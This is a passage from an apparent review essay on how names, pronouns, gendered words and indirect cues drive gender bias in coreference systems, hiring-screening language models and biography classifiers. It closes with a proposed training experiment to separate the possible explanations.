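| All four | K. Marsh visited their sibling, T. Olsen, before they opened a bakery. |

Cao and Daumé used these edits in two ways. In the first, they hid one cue at a time in the original text. In the second, they hid all four cues and restored the pronouns. They then restored names, gendered nouns or terms of address one at a time, leaving the pronouns in place.

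The two methods can rank the same cues differently. Suppose a reader's accuracy is 60% when only the pronouns are gendered and 86% when all the cues are present. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| Cue | Accuracy if restored alone | Gain | Accuracy if hidden alone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 70% | 10 | 76% | 10 |
| Gendered nouns | 75% | 15 | 85% | 1 |
| Terms of address | 75% | 15 | 85% | 1 |

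Names rank last in effect when the researcher restores cues and first when the researcher hides them. This could happen if "brother" and "Mrs." tend to appear in the same passages. Either one would then be enough to identify "she", so restoring one would help, but hiding one would matter little while the other remained. Names would help with different passages, so their effect would be the same whether they were restored or hidden.

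A reversal like this needs at least three cues besides the pronoun. With only names and nouns, A(N) is the accuracy with names restored, A(S) the accuracy with nouns restored, and A(NS) the accuracy with both restored. Restoring names raises accuracy more than restoring nouns if A(N) > A(S). Hiding names lowers accuracy by A(NS) − A(S) and hiding nouns lowers it by A(NS) − A(N), so hiding names lowers it more under the same condition. The two methods therefore rank names and nouns in the same order, though the sizes of the effects can differ.

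### What people and coreference systems relied on

Cao and Daumé gave the passages to paid online workers. They charted the accuracies and described in prose the direction of the differences and their statistical significance. Neutralising the pronouns lowered accuracy significantly. In comparisons with the original text, names were also a significant cue, while gendered nouns and terms of address were not. But when Cao and Daumé added names back to text that had only its pronouns restored, accuracy did not change significantly.

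If the cues overlapped, we would expect the opposite, because names should matter most when nothing else identifies the two people. The discrepancy may be due to chance, since one result can be statistically significant and another not, even if the true effects are similar.

The averages also understate the effect of rare cues. Every passage has pronouns and names, but only 49% have gendered nouns and 3% have terms of address. If removing terms of address such as "Mrs." lowered accuracy by 20 points in the passages that contain them, the overall average would fall by only 0.6 points.

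Neutralising only the pronouns gave about the same accuracy as making all four edits. This makes sense because a name like "Helen" can help a reader find the right person only if the pronoun has a gender to match. The accuracy lost by neutralising pronouns therefore includes everything that names, nouns and titles contribute, so it doesn't measure the effect of pronouns alone.

Cao and Daumé also tested five coreference systems: one from the Allen Institute for AI, one from Hugging Face and three from Stanford. All were significantly less accurate than the workers but mostly followed the same pattern. Their accuracy fell sharply when the pronouns were neutral. Hiding names significantly reduced the accuracy of Stanford's rule-based system.

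Cao and Daumé conclude that the systems rely heavily on gender. But some of the fall probably happened because the neutral pronouns included "xey" and "ze" as well as "they", and the systems often failed to recognise these newer words as pronouns. In a separate test on 95 documents featuring many non-binary and transgender people, the five systems found at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she" and about 90% of those of "they", but only about 13% of the newer pronouns. Two of the Stanford systems found none of the newer pronouns.

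Relying on gender also differs from stereotyping. Readers who link "she" to Helen rather than Peter will usually be right, whatever they believe about bakers. To isolate stereotypes, Cao and Daumé compared the fully edited text with the version that had its original pronouns restored. They argue that once names, gendered nouns and titles are gone, "she" can help only if something else, such as a job, suggests a person's gender. But "they" can be plural, so in the last row of the first table, Marsh and Olsen may have opened the bakery together. This ambiguity makes the fully edited text harder for a reason unrelated to stereotypes.

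Editing a finished text can also exaggerate how much people need these cues. A writer who started with only the names "K. Marsh" and "T. Olsen" might have written "before Marsh opened a bakery" to avoid the ambiguity.

### Dutch pronouns with the other cues masked

A cleaner way to study pronouns is to hide the names and gendered nouns in every version of the text and change only the pronouns. van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024), in *Transforming Dutch*, did this with a large collection of Dutch documents. They replaced names with codes such as "ANON_1" and gendered nouns with neutral ones, then made four versions of the test documents, one for each of the pronouns *hij* ("he"), *zij* ("she"), and the gender-neutral *hen* and *die*.

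Neutralising Dutch nouns is difficult because many have no neutral form. The word *vrouw* means both "woman" and "wife", so "his wife" became "his person" in one sentence. But van Boven and colleagues found only 17 errors in a sample of 1,111 replacements.

They scored a coreference system by the share of third-person singular pronouns it linked to at least one correct earlier mention. The table gives averages over five random seeds. For the last column, they trained the system on text edited the same way, with *hen* in half the documents and *die* in the other half.

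| Pronoun | Trained on original text | Trained on text with neutral pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| *hij* | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| *zij* | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| *hen* | 75.9% | 88.0% |
| *die* | 57.5% | 89.4% |

Without names and gendered nouns in the text, the system's scores for *hij* and *zij* differed by only 1.7 points, even though 79.1% of the third-person singular pronouns in the collection were masculine. This does not rule out stereotyping, because van Boven and colleagues did not separate the results by occupation.

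The low scores for *hen* and *die* have more to do with unfamiliarity than with gender. Neither word appeared as a singular personal pronoun in the original training documents, but *die* appeared thousands of times with other meanings, such as "that". After training on the edited text, the system handled all four pronouns about equally well.

Van Boven and colleagues found that hiding the names and nouns, without changing any pronouns, lowered the system's general coreference score by 4.16 points, from about 55.6 to 51.4. Training on similarly edited text, for the same number of passes, raised the score on the *hij* version to 54.4. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from the system's unfamiliarity with such text rather than from the missing information.

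Even a test that changes only pronouns has to control for grammar. *WinoPron* (2024), a corrected version of the English Winogender test, balances the grammatical forms of its pronouns. Coreference systems did worse on object forms such as "him" than on "he" or "his", and the form also affected the measured bias. If one version of a test has more object pronouns than another, a difference in their results may have nothing to do with gender.

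### Names and stated pronouns in hiring

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 hiring study, prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and gave it 120 real, anonymised résumés from 24 fields. One experiment showed every résumé with 25 men's and 25 women's names, and the other showed it with 25 gender-neutral names and three sets of stated pronouns. Separate prompts asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them.

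The study grew out of a 2024 master's thesis, so it tested old models, namely three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To limit cost, it used GPT-4 only in the pronoun experiment. The paper's list of model versions gives the same 13-billion-parameter file for two of the Llama models, including the one it describes as having 70 billion parameters.

Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. They also tended to get higher ratings for their qualifications. But in both experiments, every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The largest gap was in the pronoun experiment, where Mistral, given a prompt that asked for fairness and diversity, offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all fields, Mistral's gap was under 3 cents.

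Names and pronouns did not always have the same effect on a model. With the basic hiring prompt, Gemini's decisions differed significantly by pronoun (p = 0.006) but not by name (p = 0.48). The reverse was true of GPT-3.5 (p = 0.26 for pronouns and 0.012 for names). The decisions of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters differed clearly by both pronoun and name. For pay, the measure was the gap between the share of men's offers and the share of women's offers that were above the average. In Mistral and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this gap was about twice as large with pronouns as with names.

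The experiments differ in more than the cue, so comparing them does not establish that stated pronouns are the stronger cue for pay. The men's and women's names, such as "Jacob" and "Madison", were popular for babies in the 2000s. The neutral names came from records going back to 1910 and include "Marion", "Ollie" and "Tommie", so they may suggest older candidates. The pronoun experiment is better controlled because "Jordan" appears with all three sets of pronouns, while "Jacob" and "Madison" in the name experiment may signal differences other than gender.

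Stating one's pronouns also conveys more than gender. Many applicants don't do it, and a reader may take it as a sign of age, politics or workplace culture. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado tested the effect on 22 models by adding matching pronouns to one of two candidates' names. The models chose the candidate with stated pronouns 53.0% of the time. The advantage held for both men and women and was statistically significant in 17 of the 22 models.

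A comparison between "Jordan (she/her)" and "Jordan (he/him)" avoids part of this problem, because both candidates state their pronouns. But models may still judge a man who states his pronouns differently from a woman who states hers. A comparison between "Madison" and "Jordan (she/her)" doesn't avoid the problem, because only Jordan states pronouns. The hiring study has no version with neutral names and no pronouns, which would have shown how much stating pronouns mattered.

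A better comparison would put the pronouns in ordinary sentences, as in "She managed a team of twelve", and combine each type of name with each pronoun. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) uses part of this design. One of its comparisons changes a person's name and pronouns together, and another changes only the pronouns of someone with a gender-neutral name.

Later hiring studies have mostly examined names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women on Japanese résumés, even when instructed to disregard names and gender. It attributes the bias to models inferring gender from names. Rozado's results fit this account, since the models chose men and women equally often after Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and split each label evenly between the genders.

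The preference may depend on the task. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 400 first names, half men's and half women's, associated with five ethnic groups. Models showed little or no bias on average when they compared a résumé with a clear job description, but individual cases could still differ. One model, Nemotron, gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Because both gender and ethnicity changed, we can't tell from this example which one mattered.

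### How a job changes the gender of a name

A language model may treat a name as gender-neutral on its own but not on a nurse's résumé. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied this inside four open-weight models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the lists of numbers that each model uses to represent nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", in thousands of Wikipedia sentences. They then found the direction along which the pairs differed most and measured each name's position on it, much as Gonen and Goldberg's formula places words between "she" and "he". A higher value means that the model represents the name as more female.

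An and colleagues left "Mary" and "John" out of the word pairs, so the direction came from gendered words alone. A simple program could still use a name's position along that direction to guess whether most people with that name were women, and it was right for 68% to 81% of names, depending on the model. The models evidently represent names and gendered words in partly the same way, which makes it harder to treat them as two separate cues.

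Next, An and colleagues gave the models sentences of the form "[Name] is a nurse. Is [Name] male or female?", with 470 names and 28 occupations. They compared the name's position before and after the occupation, and used "person" in place of an occupation as a control. Names moved in the direction of the gender that mostly holds the job, and the models' answers shifted the same way. Ambiguous names moved the most. Strongly male or female names moved less, except in OLMo.

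Tests that use neutral names are harder to interpret when other words in the sentence suggest a gender. If a researcher changes "Mary" to "Taylor" in a sentence about a nurse, the model may still treat Taylor as a woman because of the job. The edit would then have little effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that names don't affect the model's output.

Names also influenced the jobs that models predicted. An and colleagues used a dataset of biographies in which names and gendered pronouns were already blank. For each occupation, they took 270 biographies, half about women and half about men. They inserted each of the 470 names and asked for the person's occupation, which required over 3.5 million prompts per model. One biography describes someone who wrote a book of daily devotions for sports fans. Llama 3.1 correctly answered "pastor" when the name was "Luis" or "Logan", but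 "journalist" when it was "Alejandra" or "Margarete".

For each occupation, An and colleagues measured the correlation between the share of people with a given name who are women and how often the model recognised the occupation when the text used that name. In Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.68 for dietitians, who are mostly women, and −0.55 for pastors, who are mostly men. These figures show how consistently accuracy rises or falls as names become more female, but not by how much, so a strong correlation can accompany a small difference in accuracy.

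Because the pronouns stayed blank, the differences come from the names. However, the blanks did not remove every gendered word. One dietitian's biography mentions "becoming a new mom", which contradicts a name like "Duc". Llama 3.1 called Duc a personal trainer and Bonnie a dietitian, and the contradiction could have affected its answer for Duc.

A name's position inside the model only partly explained these predictions. It matched the direction of bias for many occupations, but it missed the bias for nurses and journalists and suggested a bias for physicians and accountants that did not appear in the answers. The correlation also doesn't show that the model uses this position when it predicts a job. To test that, An and colleagues would have had to change the position and see whether the prediction changed.

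### Do names and pronouns vary independently in ProText?

Most of these tests use short prompts or ask for a single answer. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) instead studies what happens when a model rewrites a whole message. Its dataset has 640 English texts by 100 writers, each about a person identified by a name, occupation, title or family term. The table gives the number of texts for each combination of name and pronoun.

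| Name | "He" | "She" | "They" | No pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 15 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Female | 0 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Ambiguous | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Names and pronouns therefore don't vary independently. No text combines a man's name with "she" or a woman's name with "he", because the writers found such combinations confusing. Researchers can use the ambiguous names to study pronouns, and the texts without pronouns to study names, but they can't see which cue a model follows when the two conflict. Even these comparisons are imperfect. Each text was written separately rather than edited from another, so a difference between two cells of the table could come from the subject or style of the texts.

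In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the texts as journalism or to make them funnier. When a text contained "he" or "she", the models gave the person the wrong gender less than 5% of the time. In texts with a male or female name, the models could have relied on either the name or the pronoun, because the two always agreed. But the texts about occupations include 20 in which a stereotypically male worker, such as a firefighter, is "she", and 20 in which a stereotypically female worker is "he". The error rate was low there too, so an explicit pronoun seems to override the stereotype of a job.

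When the text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she" in line with stereotypes. For people described in neutral terms, the models added "he" more often than "she". Errors were most common with titles and family terms. In one example, GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" for a Mrs. Thompson. Kotek and colleagues count this as misgendering because the text uses "they". But "Mrs." is a gendered word, so the model was not relying on a stereotype the way it would be if it called an unnamed nurse "she".

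A program could easily add the missing combinations by changing "he" to "she" in the 15 texts with men's names and leaving everything else alone. Each edited text would also form a matched pair with its original. If the model then wrote "he" in its version of an edited text, the name would have had more influence than the pronoun.

### Which cue a model uses and where it learned it

Tests like these show which cue a trained model responds to, but not which training text taught it to do so. In the Dutch experiment, the system trained on edited text had no examples of *hij* in its coreference training, yet it handled 86.9% of the uses of *hij* in the test correctly. Van Boven and colleagues attribute this to the much larger body of text used earlier to train the underlying language model. The test answers alone could not show which of the two training stages taught the system to use the pronoun.

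The same uncertainty affects explanations of models' preference for women in hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* suggests that models may be overcompensating to avoid appearing biased, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* links the preference to the training that aligns models with human values. Either could be right, but neither study tested its explanation by changing the training text.

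Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by running these tests on pairs of models whose training text differs in a known way. EleutherAI has published one such pair, a Pythia model and a copy retrained with feminine pronouns but unchanged names. Both models could complete simple sentences about jobs that differ only in the name. If men's and women's names had less effect on the retrained copy, that would be evidence that the original model's response to names depended partly on the pronouns that appeared near them in training.

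## Bias that remains when names and gendered words are removed

Hiding names and pronouns rarely removes all of a model's bias. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured the bias that remains in real text. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained programs to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation. They trained each program twice, once on this text unchanged and once with the person's first name and eleven gendered words removed: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "Mr.", "Mrs." and "Ms."

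For each occupation c, they calculated

Gap(c) = share of women recognised − share of men recognised

When the text included names and pronouns, the simplest program recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test but 11.6% of those the program recognised, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the occupation has.

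Deleting the names and the eleven words narrowed the gaps and hardly affected accuracy, but the gaps stayed large in some occupations. The programs also still tended to recognise people less often in jobs held mostly by the other gender. The table gives the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women.

| Program | Full text | Names and listed words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Based on which words appear | 0.85 | 0.74 |
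| Based on word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

These correlations show how closely the gaps follow the make-up of each occupation, but not how large the gaps are. For that, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, combine the gaps for all C occupations into one figure:

Gap(RMS) = √[(1/C) Σ Gap(c)²]

Squaring prevents a gap in favour of women from cancelling out one in favour of men. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) used this measure on the same collection of biographies, with a classifier built on RoBERTa. Removing gender markers such as pronouns reduced the combined gap by only about a fifth, from 14.27 points to 11.22.

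### Differences in what the biographies describe

A gap between men and women can remain even if a program hasn't inferred anyone's gender. Suppose a program correctly identifies 80% of surgeons whose biographies describe operations and 40% of those whose biographies mostly describe teaching. If 70% of the men's biographies and 40% of the women's describe operations, and the rest mostly describe teaching, the program will identify 68% of the men and 56% of the women. This 12-point gap arises although the program has used no information about gender.

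De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that men and women in the same occupation may have different specialities or describe similar work differently. A woman whom the program overlooks is harmed just as much either way. But a researcher looking for the source of the gap would need to edit descriptions of the work, because changing names or pronouns could not remove the gap.

### Gendered words that the list missed

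De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested whether the edited biographies still revealed gender. They took 1,000 biographies of each gender from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not be used to guess gender. In the full collection, gender can be guessed correctly from occupation alone at least 62% of the time, according to *TaCo* (2023). Even in the balanced sample, one program guessed correctly 65.5% of the time and another 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance.

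The words that helped most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". All five are gendered, so incomplete lists of words to remove explain at least part of the remaining bias here. The neural network also gave "women" more weight when it predicted occupations from edited text than when it had names and pronouns. However, some uses of these words may describe the person's work rather than their gender, since a doctor of either gender can specialise in women's health.

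Removing a longer list of words would help, but probably not enough. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) studied letters for applicants to a medical residency programme, with all names and gendered pronouns replaced by female ones. Models still guessed the applicant's gender correctly 63% of the time. After the researchers masked the adjectives, verbs and nouns that had helped the models most, accuracy fell only to 60%. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can exceed 50% accuracy by guessing whichever gender is more common. An F1 score that gives both genders equal weight was 57% before the masking.

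The method in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) removes names and web addresses from résumés first, then words such as "salesman" and "waitress", then hobbies, and finally the words that best predict gender. Measuring bias after each step could show how much each kind of cue contributes to it, although the answer would depend on the order of removal if the cues overlap. The last step also risks deleting information about a person's skills. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible.

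### Hobbies, colleges and fields of work

Some words reveal gender only because men and women differ in how often they do what the words describe. Romanov and colleagues give the example of softball. A program that predicts occupations should raise the probability of "software engineer" when a biography mentions coding, but it should not lower that probability because the biography also mentions softball. It may still lower it if few of the software engineers in its training text play softball.

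A college can be an even stronger cue. *The Resume Paradox* (2023) describes a screening tool that penalised résumés mentioning women's colleges. The tool was built to find applicants who resembled a company's mostly male idea of a successful employee. Deleting applicants' names would not have helped, because a women's college reveals an applicant's gender nearly as well as a name does.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how 18 language models respond to indirect cues to gender. They wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The hobbies meant to signal a man included building computers and following mixed martial arts, and those meant to signal a woman included baking pastries. The models identified the intended gender with F1 scores between 0.911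 and 0.980, mostly from hobbies and activities.

These scores are high partly because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped hobbies, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less about gender. The models' hiring decisions differed less by gender within an ethnic group than by ethnicity. A model can therefore detect a gender cue almost perfectly without the cue having much effect on its decisions.

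Researchers can test whether a cue works through gender by removing gender from the model's internal numbers and checking whether the cue still affects its decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) did this for race. Adding either a historically Black college or a mostly white one to anonymous résumés biased the models' decisions. The bias fell significantly when the researchers removed a direction associated with race, found using separate data, from the models' internal numbers. This suggests that the college affected decisions at least partly because the models associated it with race.

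### Turning changed representations back into text

Researchers who choose hobbies or colleges in advance can test only the cues they think of. Avitan and colleagues instead changed gender inside a model and looked at which words changed with it. They used one model, an encoder, to turn each biography into a list of numbers. They then adjusted the numbers for men's biographies to match the average and spread of those for women's, and used a second model to turn the new numbers back into text. They also did the reverse, adjusting the numbers for women's biographies to match men's.

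The second model changes some words even when the numbers stay the same, so Avitan and colleagues compared each word's frequency in the altered biographies with its frequency in biographies the model rebuilt from unaltered numbers.

Changing men's biographies to women's made "Ms." and "she's" more common, as expected, but also "domestic" and "maternal". "Enterprise" and "hardware" became rarer. Changing women's biographies to men's made "developer" more common and "classrooms" rarer. In the rewritten biographies of male doctors, "Ms." often replaced "Dr." One biography, of a lawyer named Barry Wax, mentioned "a variety of different issues", while the version about Ms. Wax listed labour law, real estate, bankruptcy and family law.

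The encoder evidently represents gender together with kinds of work and status, so editing only names and pronouns would miss part of what it has learned. But the rebuilt texts also contain invented details, such as a changed year in the Wax biography, and some of the words that shifted most have no obvious connection with gender, so the listed words are best treated as candidates for further tests. For example, replacing "hardware" with an equally common neutral word in real biographies would show whether "hardware" affects predictions.

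Avitan and colleagues also added biographies rebuilt with the opposite gender to the original training text. With their strongest version of the method, the combined gap fell to 10.59 points, slightly below the 11.22 they got by removing gender markers. The added biographies also made the training set larger, and the researchers did not test whether adding unaltered copies would have a similar effect.

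### Associations that pass through other words

A cue can influence a model even if it has nothing to do with the person described. This is a form of semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in a prompt shifts the output towards its own meaning. For instance, if a prompt mentions that a man likes yellow, a model may predict that he drives a school bus.

*Guilt by Association* tested leakage in nine models: two versions each of four small open-weight models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts used 124 concepts stereotypically associated with one gender, such as a nail salon or boxing. Saying that someone shops at a cosmetics store is a direct mention, while saying that they only walk past it, as in the earlier example, is an indirect one.

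When the prompt mentioned a female-associated concept only indirectly, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over male and female concepts, indirect mention had 73% of the effect of direct mention. The figure was 81% when measured by the next-word probabilities of four of the models.

Removing every gendered detail about the subject of a biography would therefore leave some cues in place. If the text mentions that the person's office is above a nail salon, a model may still lean towards "she". The effect is probably weaker in a full biography than in these prompts, which contain little else and ask directly for a gender. The comparison sentences were also imperfect, since even neutral concepts such as a coffee shop, mentioned indirectly, moved the next-word probabilities slightly towards women.

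All nine models had learned from ordinary text, so the study can't show which training sentences led them to associate the cosmetics store with women. In *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, Dawkins (2021) came closer by changing the training text of a coreference system. The test sentences follow the pattern "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." They contain no names or gendered words, but writers use "beautiful" more often for women.

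The system found the right person 64.2% of the time when the answer was a stereotypically female occupation and 46.8% when it was a stereotypically male one, a gap of 17.4 points. After Dawkins added gender-swapped sentences to the system's training text, the gap fell to 6.4 points. The swaps changed words such as "he" and "she" but not "nurse" or "beautiful", which suggests that part of the link between "nurse" and "beautiful" depended on gendered words elsewhere.

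However, all the adjectives in the test are stereotypically female. A system that preferred nurses to doctors whatever the adjective would have a gap of 100 points. Adding stereotypically male adjectives would reveal such a preference. Dawkins tried the same swap with four sets of debiased embeddings. The gap fell with three of them, though by only 0.2 points with one. With the fourth, it rose from 14.3 to 27.0.

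*Bias in Bios* gives another example of a gender association that remains after editing. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their neural network on biographies with "she" removed, then tested it on biographies that contained the word. The network gave "she" more weight than a network trained on the full text did. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which came from unedited web text and let the network respond to a word missing from its training examples.

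### Sentences whose words lean towards neither gender

If remaining bias came only from cues in the test text, it should disappear in sentences that have none. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* tested this with a method called UnStereoEval. It gives each word w a score based on the Pile:

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

A positive score means that the word is more closely associated with "she" than with "he", and a negative score means the opposite. In the invented example from the background section, "nurse" had a PMI of log 3 with "she" and log 0.5 with "he", so its score is log 6, or about 1.8. A sentence's score is whichever of its words' scores is furthest from zero. The main tests used only sentences with scores between −0.65 and 0.65.

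To get enough sentences, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write sentences built around 500 words with scores close to zero. They made two versions of each sentence, such as "He hung up the telephone" and "She hung up the telephone". They counted a model as fair on a pair if it assigned neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

The 28 models treated only 9% to 41% of the pairs fairly. Applying the filter made little difference. On the shortest set of sentences, it changed the share of fair results by at most 1.33 points. The paper concludes that bias does not come solely from gender-related words in a sentence. This conclusion applies to the test sentences, and the bias could still have originated in the many gendered words in the models' training text.

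Part of the result may come from the test itself. The filter checks only the most gendered word in a sentence, so a sentence with five words that each score 0.5 can pass. If these words acted independently and the scores used natural logarithms, together they would multiply the odds of "she" over "he" by about 12. Only about 46% of the English words in the researchers' vocabulary had a score. The filter would also have let through some sentences with names such as "Brad", although a separate check by ChatGPT removed the examples given in the paper.

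A more basic problem is that the fairness measure, like the MALoR score Hossain and colleagues used, can't distinguish a reaction to the wording from a general preference for one gender.

### A general preference for masculine forms

The UnStereoEval results only partly support the idea that models choose "he" by default when nothing else determines the pronoun. Each model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it preferred "she" minus the percentage in which it preferred "he". On the shortest filtered sentences, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model scored −61 and the 2.8-billion-parameter one scored +52, although both had trained on the same text. The smaller model scored +56 when trained on a version of that text without near-duplicates. A masculine default can't explain these reversals, which may depend on details of training that have little to do with gender.

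But all the models preferred "he" by at least 48 points on the filtered WinoBias sentences. Those sentences are about people in occupations, while the ones written by ChatGPT cover many subjects. The models may therefore default to "he" mainly when a text introduces someone by their job.

Speech translation provides clearer evidence. The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't mark the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation must use the masculine *diventato* or the feminine *diventata* for "become". In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. The models were trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count both forms of each word in it. On average, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of occurrences, depending on the language.

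When the main model used a feminine form, the masculine form of the same word had been more common in training 85.5% to 92.1% of the time, so the model doesn't simply copy the more common form of each word. This alone doesn't show that the frequency of each form in training has no effect, because the speaker's voice can also affect the model's output. For *diventato*, the masculine form made up 57% of uses in the training text, but the model gave the feminine form a probability of 99% in one recording.

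To remove the influence of the voice, Conti and colleagues replaced the audio information with zeros, so the model had only the earlier words of its translation to go on. Its average preference for masculine forms was 74% to 81%, higher than their share of the training text. Conti and colleagues conclude that models learn a broad masculine skew rather than the pattern of each word.

This skew toward masculine forms varies, and it is not always stronger than in the training text. Without audio, the main model preferred masculine forms 85% to 88% of the time in places where the full model had chosen a masculine form, but 58% to 71% of the time where it had chosen a feminine one. Gendered words earlier in the translation could explain some of this difference. A second type of model preferred masculine forms 63% to 64% of the time without audio, less than their share of its training text.

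Avitan and colleagues found a similar tendency when they erased gender from women's biographies instead of changing it. Readers took 66% of the resulting texts to be about men, compared with 11% of the originals. But erasing gender from men's biographies made "Ms." more common, so the method did not shift texts only toward men.

A masculine default can explain why a model writes "he" for an unnamed worker, but it can't by itself explain why the model is more likely to do so for a mechanic than for a nurse, or why the programs in *Bias in Bios* were worse at identifying the occupations of men in mostly female jobs.

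### An experiment to separate the explanations

Incomplete lists can leave chains of association in place. "Ballet" can make a job seem female only if "ballet" itself has appeared near "she", women's names or other gendered words. If researchers balanced every gendered word and name throughout a model's training text, these chains could not form. Most edits cover much less. Nadkarni and colleagues, for example, changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned certain jobs, so links could still form through other documents.

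Researchers could separate the explanations by training models from scratch on four versions of the same text. In each version, they would swap gendered words and exchange matched names in a random half of the documents covered by the edit, so that the models still learned to use both pronouns.

| Training text | What a smaller difference between jobs than in the previous version would suggest |
|---|---|
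| A: usual word list and names balanced in documents that mention the jobs | Starting point |
| B: longer word list and names balanced in the same documents | The usual list had missed gendered words |
| C: longer word list and names balanced in all documents | Chains ran through other documents |
| D: as C, with job titles also exchanged | Other cues had survived every list |

In version D, a program would swap "nurse" and "mechanic" in a random half of the documents that mention either. Both titles would then appear in roughly the same mix of contexts, including any gender cues that the researchers had overlooked. If the models still treated the two jobs differently on average, the likely cause would be the test, which might contain a sentence that suits one job better than the other. The program would also have to swap related words such as "nursing", and some of the edited text would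 be absurd.

For each job j, the researchers would measure

L(j) = log [P("he") / P("she")]

in several differently worded sentences. The average of L(j) over all jobs shows a general preference for one gender, and the difference between mostly male and mostly female jobs shows stereotyping. If L is 2 for mechanics and 1 for nurses, the average is 1.5 and the difference is 1. An average that stayed well above zero in versions C and D, where "he" and "she" are about equally common, would point to a masculine default that word frequency can't explain.

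Each version would need several random starts, because the Pythia results show how easily a general preference can reverse. This would be feasible with small models. If each run used as much compute as a BabyLM model, ten runs of each version would take about 1,200 GPU-hours.
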